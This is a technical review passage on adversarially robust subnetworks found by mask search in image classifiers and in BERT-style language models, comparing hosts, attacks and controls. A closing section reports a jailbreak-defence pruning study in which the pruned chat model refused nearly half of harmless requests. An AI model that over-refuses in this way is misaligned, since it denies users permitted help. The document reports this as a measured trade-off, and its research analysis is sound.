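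When every layer keeps the same share of its weights, robust accuracy is highest at 20%. Liu and colleagues report that Ramanujan and colleagues, who searched for subnetworks that are accurate without attacks, got their best results at 50%. They infer that robustness favours sparser networks. But in Liu and colleagues' own test, robust accuracy was only 0.4 points lower at 50% than at 20%, a difference too small to confirm this.

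### Which random weights work best

Fu and colleagues tried four ways of drawing the host's weights. Three of them use a normal or a uniform distribution. The fourth, called Signed Kaiming Constant, gives every weight in a layer the same absolute value,

σ = √(2/n)

where n is the number of inputs to each unit, and picks the sign at random. All four produced robust tickets, but the signed constant weights gave the highest robust accuracy at every remaining ratio, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also gave the highest clean accuracy. The 2020 experiment on MNIST found the same advantage without attacks.

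This may be because a mask cannot rescale a weight. When weights are drawn from a normal distribution, 38% of them lie within half a standard deviation of zero, and keeping one of these has little effect. When all the weights have the same absolute value, none is too small to be useful.

Liu and colleagues point out that the magnitude of the constant weights hardly matters, because batch normalization divides each channel's signal by its standard deviation. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by a constant therefore leaves the normalized output unchanged, so they set every weight to +1 or −1. With 1% of the weights kept, their best robust accuracy was 45.06%, compared with 45.01% for signed constant weights. This result required another batch normalization at the network's output. Weights of this size produce very large output scores, which give the search almost no gradient from images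 the network classifies correctly and far too much from those it gets wrong. Without the extra normalization, robust accuracy was about four points lower.

These experiments also show that robustness in randomly initialized networks does not require trained batch normalization. Liu and colleagues' tickets are robust even though their normalization has no learned scales or shifts and only keeps running averages of the signals. The search learns only the mask, which acts on random signs.

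### Other attacks in the search and in the test

Searches that use weaker attacks find less robust tickets, so Fu and colleagues suggest that better attacks might uncover more robust tickets than theirs. Liu and colleagues replaced ten-step PGD in the search with a one-step attack, which needs less computation and carries each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 45.06% to 40.77% in ResNet34 and from 39.65% to 30.86% in ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, with ResNet34, it fell by less than half a percentage point.

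The tickets should also withstand attacks that the search did not use. Fu and colleagues tested them with two Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks, one for the ℓ∞ norm and one for ℓ2, and with Bandits, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| ResNet18 | CW, ℓ2 | CW, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | CW, ℓ∞, ε = 12/255 | Bandits, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
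| Adversarially trained | 52.78% | 48.99% | 45.91% | 66.99% |
| Ticket, 5% of weights | 51.74% | 48.07% | 45.57% | 61.18% |
| Ticket, 10% | 52.03% | 47.95% | 45.05% | 63.82% |
| Ticket, 20% | 49.35% | 45.03% | 42.45% | 65.47% |
| Ticket, 30% | 51.97% | 47.76% | 44.08% | 65.03% |
| Ticket, 50% | 49.07% | 44.85% | 42.27% | 64.10% |
| Ticket, 70% | 48.14% | 44.44% | 42.18% | 60.17% |

The tickets resist these attacks, so the search has not just fit them to PGD. The ℓ2 results are useful only for comparing the networks with each other, because the ℓ2 attack sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's length. Instead, a constant in its objective balances that length against the perturbation's effect.

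Two results in the table call for caution. The 20% ticket does almost three points worse than the 10% and 30% tickets under both CW attacks, for no obvious reason. Differences of that size between tickets may be noise, and the 2.08-point gap under PGD-20 is even smaller. Under AutoAttack, the same ticket is 3.8 points behind the trained network. Also, each network, including the one with adversarial training, loses only two to four points when the ℓ∞ limit rises from 8 to 12. This seems very little for a 50% increase, and the attack may not have made full use of the larger limit.

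### Removing rows, kernels and channels

Removing scattered weights saves little time on ordinary hardware, so removing larger blocks would be more convenient. In a convolutional layer, each filter has one small grid of weights, called a kernel, for every input channel. Fu and colleagues tried masks that keep or remove whole rows of a kernel, whole kernels or whole channels. Row and kernel masks still gave robust tickets, though less accurate ones. Channel masks gave no ticket with decent robustness.

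Fu and colleagues' explanation is that a whole block of random weights is less likely to extract robust features by chance. Larger blocks also leave the search with far fewer choices. The table applies the capacity formula H(p) to a layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3×3 kernels, with a mask that keeps 20% of the layer.

| What the mask keeps or removes | Blocks in the layer | Capacity of the mask |
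|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 589,824 | 426,000 bits |
| Rows of three weights | 196,608 | 142,000 bits |
| Kernels of nine weights | 65,536 | 47,000 bits |
| Whole channels | 256 | 185 bits |

A ResNet18 has fewer than 5,000 channels, so a channel mask for the entire network holds fewer than 5,000 bits, compared with up to 166,000 bits in the CIFAR-10 training labels.

The failure of channel masks is evidence against the selection account for random hosts. If some channels of the host already computed robust features, a search over whole channels should be able to find them. The evidence is not conclusive, because removing a channel changes the inputs to every later layer and so alters the features there. Fu and colleagues also required the same remaining ratio in each layer.

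Masks over single weights still empty many channels. Liu and colleagues examined two consecutive layers in one of their ResNet34 tickets with 1% of the weights, and 40% of the channels between those layers had no weights left. The output channels emptied in the first layer matched the input channels emptied in the second. With 256 input channels, an output channel has 2,304 weights, and a random mask that keeps 1% of them would remove them all less than once in ten billion times. So the search discards whole channels, but it also chooses among the individual weights in the channels that stay. Liu and colleagues think that removing larger blocks from random networks could still work, but they leave this for later research.

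### What training the weights adds

After finding a ticket, Fu and colleagues kept its mask and adversarially trained the remaining weights, starting from either their original random values or newly drawn ones.

When the mask kept 1% to 20% of the connections, adversarial training from the ticket's own weights changed robust accuracy by between −0.22 and +3.52 points. Choosing the connections had therefore already provided most of the robust accuracy that adversarial training could reach with the same mask. Untrained tickets fall further behind trained ones when the mask keeps nearly all connections, because they are then close to random networks.

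Tickets that were re-initialized and then trained were mostly less robust than tickets trained from their original weights. On clean CIFAR images, untrained ResNet18 tickets were about as accurate as the re-initialized and trained ones, while in WideResNet32 the re-initialized tickets were slightly more accurate.

Fu and colleagues conclude that robust scratch tickets "win better initializations", much as winning tickets do. But the search fitted the mask to the original random weights, so training from those weights starts with a network that is already robust, while training from new weights starts close to guessing. The advantage may come more from the search than from the original weights happening to be good.

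### Is adversarial training dispensable?

According to the paper's abstract, adversarial training on model weights is "not indispensable" for robustness. This is right about the weights, since the tickets are nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks, and Liu and colleagues get similar results using only +1 and −1 as weight values.

The search is still adversarial training, but each weight can take only two values, zero and its initial value. Peng and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, simply call it adversarial training.

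Fu and colleagues go further in their introduction and suggest that adversarial training might be unnecessary for robustness. Their experiment cannot support this, because they found all of these tickets by searching with adversarial examples. To support it, they would need a search that finds robust subnetworks using only clean images.

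## Robust subnetworks in image classifiers trained on clean data

Networks with standard training also contain fairly robust subnetworks, although the full networks fail under adversarial attack. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported such subnetworks in *On Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, the first version of the HYDRA paper. Fu and colleagues later compared standardly trained networks with randomly initialized ones and found that the subnetworks in the random ones were more robust.

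### Half the weights of a fragile network

Sehwag and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with standard training. It reached 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. They then used the adversarial loss to search for a mask that kept half of the weights at their trained values. The resulting subnetwork reached 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a full, adversarially trained VGG16. The attack was 50-step PGD.

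With scaled starting scores, the search begins from a mask that keeps the largest half of the weights. That mask probably leaves the host's behaviour almost unchanged, so nearly all of the 43.5% must come from the 20 epochs of search that followed. The mask had ample capacity for this, with 15.3 million bits, about 92 times as many as are needed to encode the CIFAR-10 training labels.

The experiment also included one host trained adversarially and one trained for randomized smoothing. Sehwag and colleagues searched each of the three hosts once for clean accuracy, once for robust accuracy and once for certified accuracy. This gave nine subnetworks, each with half of its host's weights. Each cell of the table shows the full host's accuracy, then the accuracy of the subnetwork found by searching for that kind of accuracy.

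| Training of the host | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% → 95.0% | 0.0% → 43.5% | 10.0% → 53.0% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% → 94.1% | 51.9% → 51.4% | 10.0% → 63.6% |
| Randomized smoothing | 83.6% → 93.7% | 31.9% → 48.8% | 61.1% → 60.7% |

When the search had the same goal as the host's training, accuracy changed by at most half a point. Every other search raised accuracy by at least ten points, including those for clean accuracy. The adversarially trained host contains a subnetwork that is 94.1% accurate on clean images, almost as accurate as a network with standard training. A mask can therefore move a host towards either robustness or clean accuracy.

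The host still affects the result. The same adversarial search gave 43.5% in the standardly trained host, 48.8% in the one trained for smoothing and 51.4% in the adversarially trained one. This 7.9-point range is small compared with the 43.5 points the search added in the standardly trained host. The experiment did not include a randomly initialized host, so it cannot show whether standard training contributed to the 43.5%.

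### Certified accuracy in the same hosts

The certified results do not depend on the strength of an attack. Sehwag and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The noise had a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 64 of the 255 brightness levels. If a share p of the copies gets the majority answer, randomized smoothing guarantees that answer for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

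r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The paper requires r to be at least 110/255. This is almost exactly the length of a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 levels, which is why the paper treats it as a guarantee at ε = 2/255. Solving for p gives about 96%. The classifier must therefore give the same correct answer on about 96 of every 100 very noisy copies.

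The standardly trained host had a certified accuracy of 10.0%, the score a network gets on ten equally common classes if it puts every noisy image in the same class. Its subnetwork reached 53.0%, so weak attacks alone don't explain the robustness of subnetworks in standardly trained hosts.

However, the 53.0% and the 43.5% come from different subnetworks. The search for certified accuracy used noisy images instead of attacked ones, with a loss that penalizes changes in the network's prediction when noise is added. The limit on the perturbation is also a quarter as large, and the guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of an image.

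The adversarially trained host gave a higher certified accuracy (63.6%) than the network trained for smoothing (61.1%). On SVHN, the house-number dataset, a subnetwork of an adversarially trained host also had higher certified accuracy, at 61.3% to 60.1%. However, the differences are small, and both hosts had training useful for this task.

### Clean accuracy, extra images and the attack

The 95.0% clean accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy in the table's first row come from separate searches and do not describe a single subnetwork. The paper does not report the clean accuracy of the subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy. It must be at least 43.5%, because an input that is classified correctly under every perturbation is also classified correctly without one. The adversarially trained VGG16 had a clean accuracy of 82.7%, and a value near 80% seems plausible for the subnetwork too. In that case,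 the mask lowered the host's clean accuracy by about 15 points.

The mask search may also have used far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues added 500,000 classifier-labeled images from TinyImages, a large collection of small web pictures. According to the appendix, pruning used similar settings to the initial training, apart from the learning rate and the number of epochs. This implies that the mask search also used the extra images, but the paper doesn't say so directly.

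If they did, the search used 550,000 images, 11 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The comparison with the adversarially trained VGG16 would still be fair, since that network was trained on the same extra images. Comparing the result with Fu and colleagues' tickets would be unfair because their searches used only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

The paper does not report an AutoAttack result for this subnetwork. In Fu and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, by 3.8 points for the adversarially trained network and 5.6 points for the random ticket with 20% of the weights. Similar drops would leave the subnetwork at about 38% to 40% robust accuracy. The drop could be larger if the subnetwork is very confident, because PGD's gradient can then vanish. Standard training tends to produce confident networks, and a mask cannot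 scale their weights down. However, PGD reduced the full host's robust accuracy to 0%, so the host's confidence was not enough to stop the attack.

The paper also does not report whether the host's batch normalization scales and shifts stayed fixed during the search, so the mask may not account for all of the 43.5%.

### One search in three kinds of host

Fu and colleagues searched for robust subnetworks in randomly initialized, standardly trained and adversarially trained networks, using a ResNet18 and a WideResNet32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the same fraction of weights was kept, the subnetworks from adversarially trained networks were always the most robust. Those from randomly initialized networks came next, and those from standardly trained networks were the least robust.

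The natural tickets confirm the main finding from the VGG16. The standardly trained ResNet18 had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, yet it contained tickets whose robustness Fu and colleagues call "decent". They report the robust accuracies of natural tickets only in graphs, so the ranking of natural and random tickets is more certain than the size of the gap between them. In the main text, they say that random tickets are more accurate than natural ones on clean images, but in the appendix they call the two comparable.

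Fu and colleagues found that adversarial ResNet18 tickets were more accurate on clean images than random ones, averaged over tickets that keep 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy was 77.33% for adversarial tickets and 75.34% for random ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 51.19% for adversarial tickets and 48.40% for random ones.

Adversarial tickets were also more robust than random tickets with the same number of remaining weights that were adversarially trained after the search. Fu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works better when the network still has all its weights.

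In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the order stayed the same at ε = 12/255 and ε = 16/255. The gap between random and natural tickets grew, even though robust accuracy falls as ε rises, which leaves less room for a gap.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks make better hosts than standardly trained ones. But they did not test random hosts, so only Fu and colleagues' experiments support ranking natural tickets below tickets from random networks. That ranking is surprising because a standardly trained network already separates the ten classes almost perfectly on clean images, and one would expect this to give the search an advantage over starting from random weights.

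### Does sensitivity to noise explain the ranking?

Fu and colleagues suggest that standard training makes a host's features too sensitive. They measured how much adding random noise of size ε to CIFAR-10 images changed the output of a ResNet18's last convolutional layer. The output changed much more in the standardly trained network than in the adversarially trained one. They infer that tickets from the standardly trained host may be less robust because they inherit this sensitivity.

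Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack when measuring robustness. In the earlier toy example, a classifier sums 100 weak coordinates and the attacker can move each by 0.4. If noise moves each coordinate up or down by 0.4 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 4. An attacker who pushes them all the same way shifts it by 40. The classifier is right 97.7% of the time on clean inputs and 96.8% with the noise, so a test with random noise would make it look almost perfectly robust, but under attack it is right only 2.3% of the time.

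The difference between the effects of the worst perturbation and random noise grows with the number of inputs. For a unit that gives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equal weight, the worst perturbation has an effect √3072 ≈ 55 times as large as typical random noise of the same size. Features that move a lot under noise will move at least as much under attack, so the measurement confirms that the standardly trained host is fragile, which was already clear from its robust accuracy of 0%. If a host's features barely move under noise, we can infer little from the measurement about how they would move under attack.

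Measuring the whole host is also a problem because the mask removes most of its weights, and the VGG16 result shows that a subnetwork can be far more robust than its host. Measuring the tickets themselves under PGD would be more informative. The shift in their features should be compared with the usual distance between images of different classes, because a network that gives every image the same features does not react to noise but is useless as a classifier.

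Some evidence in Sehwag and colleagues' table favours the explanation. The subnetwork from the host trained on noisy images for randomized smoothing had a robust accuracy of 48.8%, compared with 43.5% for the subnetwork from the standardly trained host. But the noise-trained host already had a robust accuracy of 31.9%, so its steadiness under noise may not explain the difference.

Other results from Fu and colleagues do not fit this explanation as well. They took a ResNet18 that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, gave it a new random output layer, and searched it for tickets on CIFAR-100. These tickets were less robust than tickets from a random host at every remaining ratio, by 1.68 points when 5% of the weights remained. CIFAR-100 consists of similar photographs, so a host with steady features for CIFAR-10 should have had an advantage. Searches for CIFAR-10 tickets also did worse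 in a host adversarially trained on SVHN than in a random host. The features may be less steady on images from a new dataset, but trained weights still seem to put this search at a disadvantage unless the host was adversarially trained on the same task.

### Did the search settings favour random hosts?

That disadvantage could come from the search itself, possibly because of how the weights are distributed. Fu and colleagues gave their random hosts signed constant weights, which had produced the best tickets of the four kinds they tried. Trained weights usually cluster around zero, and a mask cannot enlarge them. The ranking therefore compares trained hosts with the most favourable random host of the four kinds tried. Random hosts with normally distributed weights might have been a fairer match.

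Small weights also slow the search, because each score's update is proportional to its weight. A layer of signed constants avoids this because all its weights have the same magnitude.

The starting scores are another possible cause. Fu and colleagues do not say how they set them, but Liu and colleagues describe edge-popup as drawing them at random. If Fu and colleagues did the same, each search began with a random subset of the host's weights. This does not harm a random host, because one random subset is as good as another, but it can severely damage a trained one. *Improving Robustness by Enhancing Weak Subnets* (2022) reports that 1,000 random subnetworks of a standard ResNet-50, each keeping 70% of the channels, averaged only about 20% clean accuracy on ImageNet. A random mask that keeps 10% or 20% of the weights would probably preserve even less of what the host had learned.

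Random starting scores lowered robust accuracy by between 4 and 7 points in Sehwag and colleagues' 20-epoch searches. Fu and colleagues used 160 epochs, which may have made up some of the loss.

The scale of the starting scores can matter just as much. Liu and colleagues searched a random ResNet34 whose weights were all +1 or −1, keeping 1% of them, and drew the starting scores uniformly from −a to a. As a varied from 0.001 to 1, robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 31.0% to 41.0%. With an extra batch normalization at the output, it ranged only from 44.4% to 45.1%. The scale of the starting scores, which is unrelated to the host's features, can therefore change robust accuracy by ten points, depending on the size of the network's logits. A standardly trained host could be affected too, since confident networks have large logits.

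Liu and colleagues applied the same extra normalization to Fu and colleagues' own method. At a remaining ratio of 1%, it raised the robust accuracy of random tickets from 31.98% to 33.27% in ResNet18 and from 34.95% to 37.23% in ResNet34, but lowered it from 35.40% to 34.71% in ResNet50. The same search settings are therefore unlikely to suit all random hosts equally well.

None of this explains why adversarial tickets beat natural ones, since both come from trained hosts and unfavourable settings should have hurt both. But the settings could have pushed natural tickets below random ones. Adversarial tickets might have stayed ahead of random ones only because their hosts were robust enough to compensate.

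A loose comparison across papers even suggests the opposite order. Piras and colleagues searched random hosts for 20 epochs and reached at most about 35% accuracy under AutoAttack. Sehwag and colleagues also searched for 20 epochs, but in a standardly trained host and with scaled starting scores. Their subnetwork had 43.5% accuracy under PGD, or perhaps 38% to 40% under AutoAttack. The VGG16 search may have used extra images, which could explain some of this difference.

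Two changes to the experiment would help show whether standard training helps or hinders the search for robust subnetworks. The first is to tune the starting scores and the learning rate separately for each kind of host. The second is to add a host made by shuffling the weights within each layer of the standardly trained network, which keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys the arrangement learned in training. If natural tickets were more robust than tickets from the shuffled host, standard training would have helped, whereas if they were less robust, the features from standard training would be hindering the search.

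### Replications

No replication of either experiment seems to have been published between 2022 and 2026. Liu and colleagues re-ran both search methods with the original code and tested them with AutoAttack, but did not search standardly trained networks. The 2023 review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* repeats the claim that non-robust networks contain highly robust subnetworks, citing the original work.

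The evidence that natural tickets exist is stronger than the evidence on how they compare with random ones. Two groups found them independently, in three architectures, and the certified result does not depend on an attack. Only one group has compared the two kinds, and it used a search method designed for random networks.

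## Robust subnetworks in pretrained language models

Language models are usually pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned, which adjusts their weights to one task using labelled examples. Most searches for robust subnetworks in language models have used BERT-base, a model from 2018 with about 110 million weights. Some of these searches fine-tune the subnetwork afterwards, which makes it hard to tell how much of its robustness comes from the mask.

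### Attacks on words

Unlike a pixel value, a word can't be changed slightly, so an attacker has to replace it or misspell it. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) tests its subnetworks with three such attacks. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with synonyms until the prediction changes. In a film review, it might replace "dull" with "boring". BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacements that keep the sentence fluent, and TextBugger also misspells words.

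These attacks have no perturbation bound ε and instead rely on automatic checks that the new text resembles the original. The checks cannot guarantee that the correct label stays the same, so some of the errors may be on sentences whose meaning has changed. This makes accuracy under attack a rougher measure for text than for images.

A mask search needs gradients, and there is no gradient for swapping one word for another. The search therefore perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model:

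δ(t+1) = Π[ δ(t) + η · g / ‖g‖ ]

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. The image attack moves every pixel value by the same amount, whereas this one takes a step of fixed length η in the direction of the gradient. Zheng and colleagues set no bound on the total perturbation, so only the number and length of the steps limit it (five steps of 0.03 on their three main tasks).

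A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real word, so the search does not use the attacks in the test. This makes success in the test more convincing, because the search cannot have fitted the mask to TextFooler's particular substitutions.

### Learning a mask, then fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues propose a "Robust Lottery Ticket Hypothesis". It holds that a pretrained language model contains subnetworks that become more robust than the full model, and about as accurate, when trained alone from their pretrained weights. They also expect these subnetworks to train faster. The subnetworks are winning tickets rather than robust scratch tickets because their weights still have to be trained. The method has four steps.

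1. Fine-tune BERT on the task in the usual way.
2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask for 20 epochs on perturbed embeddings.
3. Apply the mask to BERT's original pretrained weights.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights for three epochs on clean text.

Instead of using straight-through estimation, the search gives each weight a noisy gate and penalizes open gates, much as Tsayag and Lindenbaum's method does. The formula for the gate is different:

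s = σ( (log(u / (1 − u)) + log α) / β )

m = max(0, min(1, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the function that maps any number into that range, β controls how abruptly the gate switches, and α is learned. The gate is fully closed when s is below 1/12 and fully open when s is above 11/12. After the search, the method removes the weights with the lowest α, so a single search gives masks of every sparsity.

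The main tasks were classifying film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News) and single sentences from film reviews (SST-2). Zheng and colleagues compared the tickets with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training on embeddings, and InfoBERT, a fine-tuning method based on information theory. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Network, after fine-tuning | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
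| Full BERT | 12.2% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Full BERT, FreeLB | 27.2% | 24.3% | 14.4% |
| Full BERT, InfoBERT | 32.4% | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Robust ticket | 55.6% | 28.5% | 26.7% |
| Random mask, same sparsity in each layer | 7.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Mask learned without the adversarial loss | 5.4% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Magnitude pruning instead of mask learning | 15.1% | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| Robust ticket with new random weights | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

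The tickets' clean accuracy was within about a point of fully fine-tuned BERT's on all three tasks. They beat both defences in eight of the nine combinations of task and attack, and FreeLB narrowly won the ninth. They also did better on three sentence-pair tasks. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 24.8% to 47.2%.

These tickets are much denser than the image tickets, keeping 80% of the weights on IMDB, 60% on AG News and 70% on SST-2. Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10% to 90% and reported the most robust ticket for each task. This selection may inflate the results slightly, but it can hardly explain a 23-point lead over InfoBERT on IMDB.

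### Does the robustness come from the mask or the new weights?

The final fine-tuning uses only clean text, so information from the perturbed embeddings used in the search can reach the finished network only through the mask. When an ablation removed the adversarial loss from the search, the subnetworks were less robust than full BERT, though about as accurate on clean text.

But the mask might not be robust by itself. After the second step, Zheng and colleagues had a masked network with frozen weights, the closest counterpart to the natural tickets in image classifiers. They report accuracy under attack only after the last step, which lets every remaining weight change. The mask may have only removed weights that ordinary fine-tuning would have used to learn fragile features. The robust features could then have formed during fine-tuning, in which case neither the selection account nor the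 construction account would describe what happened.

Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that some pretrained weights contribute nothing to accuracy but harm robustness. To test the role of the weights, they kept the mask but replaced the ticket's pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning. Robustness almost disappeared, so the pattern of connections alone does not make the ticket robust. A BERT without pretraining might be just as fragile with any mask or with none, however, which limits what the test shows.

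In another test, they kept all of BERT's connections but gave random values to the weights outside the ticket. After three epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy under TextFooler was 13.4% on IMDB, 21.8% on AG News and 15.7% on SST-2, higher than ordinary BERT on all three. After ten epochs, it reached 27.5% on SST-2, slightly above the ticket's 26.7%. On that task, randomizing the weights outside the ticket worked about as well as removing them, but only with longer fine-tuning.

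### Masks that settle early

Zheng and colleagues' method is slow because its search takes 20 epochs. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, found that a much shorter search can work if the mask removes larger parts of BERT. These parts are attention heads, which combine information from different words, and neurons in the layers between them. Each head and neuron gets an importance coefficient, and a penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero.

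Adversarial training adjusts the weights and the coefficients together, so this is not strictly a mask search. Every 0.05 epochs, the method checks which heads and neurons it would remove. The adversarial training stops when this choice has barely changed five times in a row, typically after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. The method then removes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, resets the remaining weights to their pretrained values, and fine-tunes them for ten epochs on clean text.

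The table shows accuracy under TextFooler and training speed relative to adversarial training with PGD. The times include the search.

| Method | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.8% | 28.6% | 17.9% | 6.8–10.1× |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 30.2% | 36.8% | 18.1% | 1× |
| Adversarial training, FreeLB | 35.0% | 34.8% | 29.4% | 1.2–1.4× |
| Zheng and colleagues' ticket | 58.6% | 35.2% | 28.6% | 0.4× |
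| Early ticket | 63.8% | 41.0% | 28.8% | 7.0–13.7× |
| Early ticket, no adversarial loss | 6.4% | 31.0% | 13.9% | – |
| Random mask | 6.2% | 19.4% | 9.1% | – |

The speed-up of 7 to 13 times comes mainly from fine-tuning without attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning of the full BERT is already 7 to 10 times as fast as PGD training, and the early ticket is a little faster still because it is smaller.

Xi and colleagues describe their finding as robust connectivity emerging early in training. The choice of heads and neurons settles early, but they measured robustness only after ten more epochs of fine-tuning. Researchers had also drawn tickets from BERT early in training without any attacks, so early settling is not specific to robustness.

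A mask that selects 60% of BERT's 36,864 neurons and five sixths of its 144 heads holds at most about 36,000 bits. Zheng and colleagues' IMDB mask, which selects from about 85 million individual weights, could hold about 61 million bits. The coarser mask gave a more robust network on IMDB, so the larger capacity was not necessary. This fits the idea that some parts of pretrained BERT are better starting points for robust features than others. In random image classifiers, by contrast, removing whole channels failed, although those subnetworks had no fine-tuning to compensate for a coarse mask.

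The number of heads and neurons removed from each layer may matter as much as which ones are removed. When Xi and colleagues removed the same share from every layer, accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack fell from 63.8% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A fair random control should therefore remove as many heads and neurons from each layer as the learned mask does. Zheng and colleagues matched their random masks this way, and the masks still failed.

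The comparison also weakens some of Zheng and colleagues' results. They had fine-tuned ordinary BERT for three epochs, whereas Xi and colleagues used ten. The tickets' lead over ordinary BERT shrank from 21.7 points to 10.7 on SST-2 and from 13.6 to 6.6 on AG News, though other settings may have differed too. FreeLB now beat the tickets on SST-2 under all three attacks. The tickets kept their large lead only on IMDB. The two papers share several authors, so this was not an independent test.

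### Masks alone against dataset bias

In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) tested masks on frozen weights, but they studied dataset bias instead of attacks. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who searched random ResNets.) In one of their datasets, MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence pairs that share many words are usually labeled "implies", so a model can do well by looking for shared words. In a second dataset, HANS, shared words don't predict the label, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

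HANS tests models on fixed sentences, not ones altered by an attacker. A model could ignore the words shared by the premise and hypothesis and still fail when TextFooler swaps in a synonym, so these experiments provide no evidence of adversarial robustness. They do show how much a mask can change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights.

The search needs a way to discourage the mask from using the bias. A simple linear model first predicts the label from word overlap alone, giving probabilities p_b. The search then applies the usual loss to

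softmax(log p_m + log p_b)

where p_m is the masked network's prediction. Suppose there are two labels and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.5. If the linear model gives it 0.9, the combined probability is 0.9 and the loss is only 0.11. If the linear model gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The mask therefore learns mostly from examples that word overlap gets wrong.

The table shows results for BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, and for RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same family. The searches started from models fine-tuned in the standard way.

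| Accuracy on HANS | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| The same weights, mask keeps half | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| All weights fine-tuned with the debiasing loss | 76.3% | 76.2% |

In both models, the mask achieved about 87% of the gain from fine-tuning every weight with the debiasing loss, and it lowered MNLI accuracy by less than two points. At a remaining ratio of 30%, the BERT-large search failed for some random seeds, and mean accuracy on HANS fell to 60.2%. Raising the sparsity gradually during the search raised the mean to 70.2%.

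In BERT-base, subnetworks reached nearly 100% accuracy on HANS, but only when the search for them also used 30,000 labelled training pairs from HANS. Liu and colleagues conclude that even a biased BERT contains almost unbiased subnetworks. However, the search may simply have fitted the mask to HANS. A mask that keeps half the weights in BERT-base's main layers can hold about 135 times as many bits as the labels of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs.

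They also searched pretrained BERT-base without fine-tuning it. Masks that kept more than half of its weights performed about as well as the full model fine-tuned with the debiasing loss, even though everything specific to the task had to come from the mask. Fine-tuned hosts still gave better subnetworks overall, and on MNLI a little over half of the usual fine-tuning gave most of the benefit. Ordinary training on the task therefore helped this search, whereas in Fu and colleagues' image experiments, standardly trained hosts did worse than random ones.

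### The need for random masks

A carefully chosen subnetwork may train well only because almost any subnetwork would. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) give an example from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a language model's answers to determine the reward. They trained random subsets of 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. On mathematics and sorting tasks, training nearly any of the 20 subsets worked at least as well as training every weight, even though any two subsets shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights. Performance collapsed only when fewer than about 0.01% of the weights could change.

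The other 99% of the weights stayed in place and still contributed to the output, so these are not subnetworks in the sense used for BERT. Adewuyi and colleagues tested task performance, not robustness. Their result is still a good reason to require random masks as a control whenever researchers train a subnetwork after choosing it.

Zheng and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both tested random masks as a control, and these did badly under attack. On IMDB and AG News, random masks lowered clean accuracy by only about a point, so the choice of weights matters much more for robustness than for ordinary performance. Liu and colleagues compared learned masks with magnitude pruning instead, so their results don't show how a random mask would do on HANS.

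### Newer language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have searched current language models for subnetworks that resist word substitutions.

The closest recent work concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chat model give harmful answers. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights without retraining the rest. They scored each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the signals it receives while the model writes an answer. They then removed weights that scored much higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The method requires neither gradients nor jailbreak prompts.

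Pruning reduced the success rates of four kinds of jailbreak from 46–54% to 0.7–22%. Since no weights were retrained, the improvement must come from removing weights. But the pruned model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, so some of its resistance may come from a greater tendency to refuse. Its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. The main comparison doesn't include a randomly pruned model, which would show how much the improvement depends on which weights were removed.

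## Pruning that never uses adversarial examples

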